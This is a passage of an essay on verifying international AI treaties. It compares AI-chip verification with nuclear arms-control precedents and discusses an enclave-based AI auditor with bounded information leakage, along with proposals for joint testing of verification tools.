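*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) is more optimistic, arguing that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Arms control offers some support for this view. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that nearly all states agreed to tell international inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities were. Under the INF Treaty and the later START treaties, Washington and Moscow also told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the secrecy problem for AI chips could be reduced to a level that nuclear negotiators have handled before. This conclusion is more convincing for where chips are located than for what they are used to compute.

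*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) tests one way to check the work itself. An AI auditor examines private material inside a sealed part of a processor and answers questions about it, so the person asking never sees the material. The number of questions is limited to keep that person from reconstructing the material from the answers. By the paper's calculation, each session can leak at most about 80 bits, or 80 yes-or-no answers. In trials on software, including some written to break the rules, the system told compliant code from non-compliant code.

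A limit of 80 bits per session would make it impractical to steal a model through the auditor's answers, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take 200 billion sessions. But the limit restricts the amount of information, not its value, so a single yes-or-no answer could still reveal whether a cluster supports a country's nuclear forces. One version of the system also sends some of the material to an outside AI company, which a government would be unlikely to allow for military work.

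Daley cites other recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. He considers the method useful but says the work does not show that a whole monitoring system could keep secrets from a hostile state. Rules about what inspectors collect also cannot restrict what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere. He recommends that governments test whether each tool leaks information when it is queried repeatedly and when its output is combined with other data, and that they let the inspected side audit what the tool recorded.

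Joint tests could begin before any treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for that schedule and proposes short rounds of testing that governments and companies could revise as they went. Such tests could show how large a run could be and still escape detection by a given tool. Each government would still have to decide whether it could tolerate a hidden run of that size.
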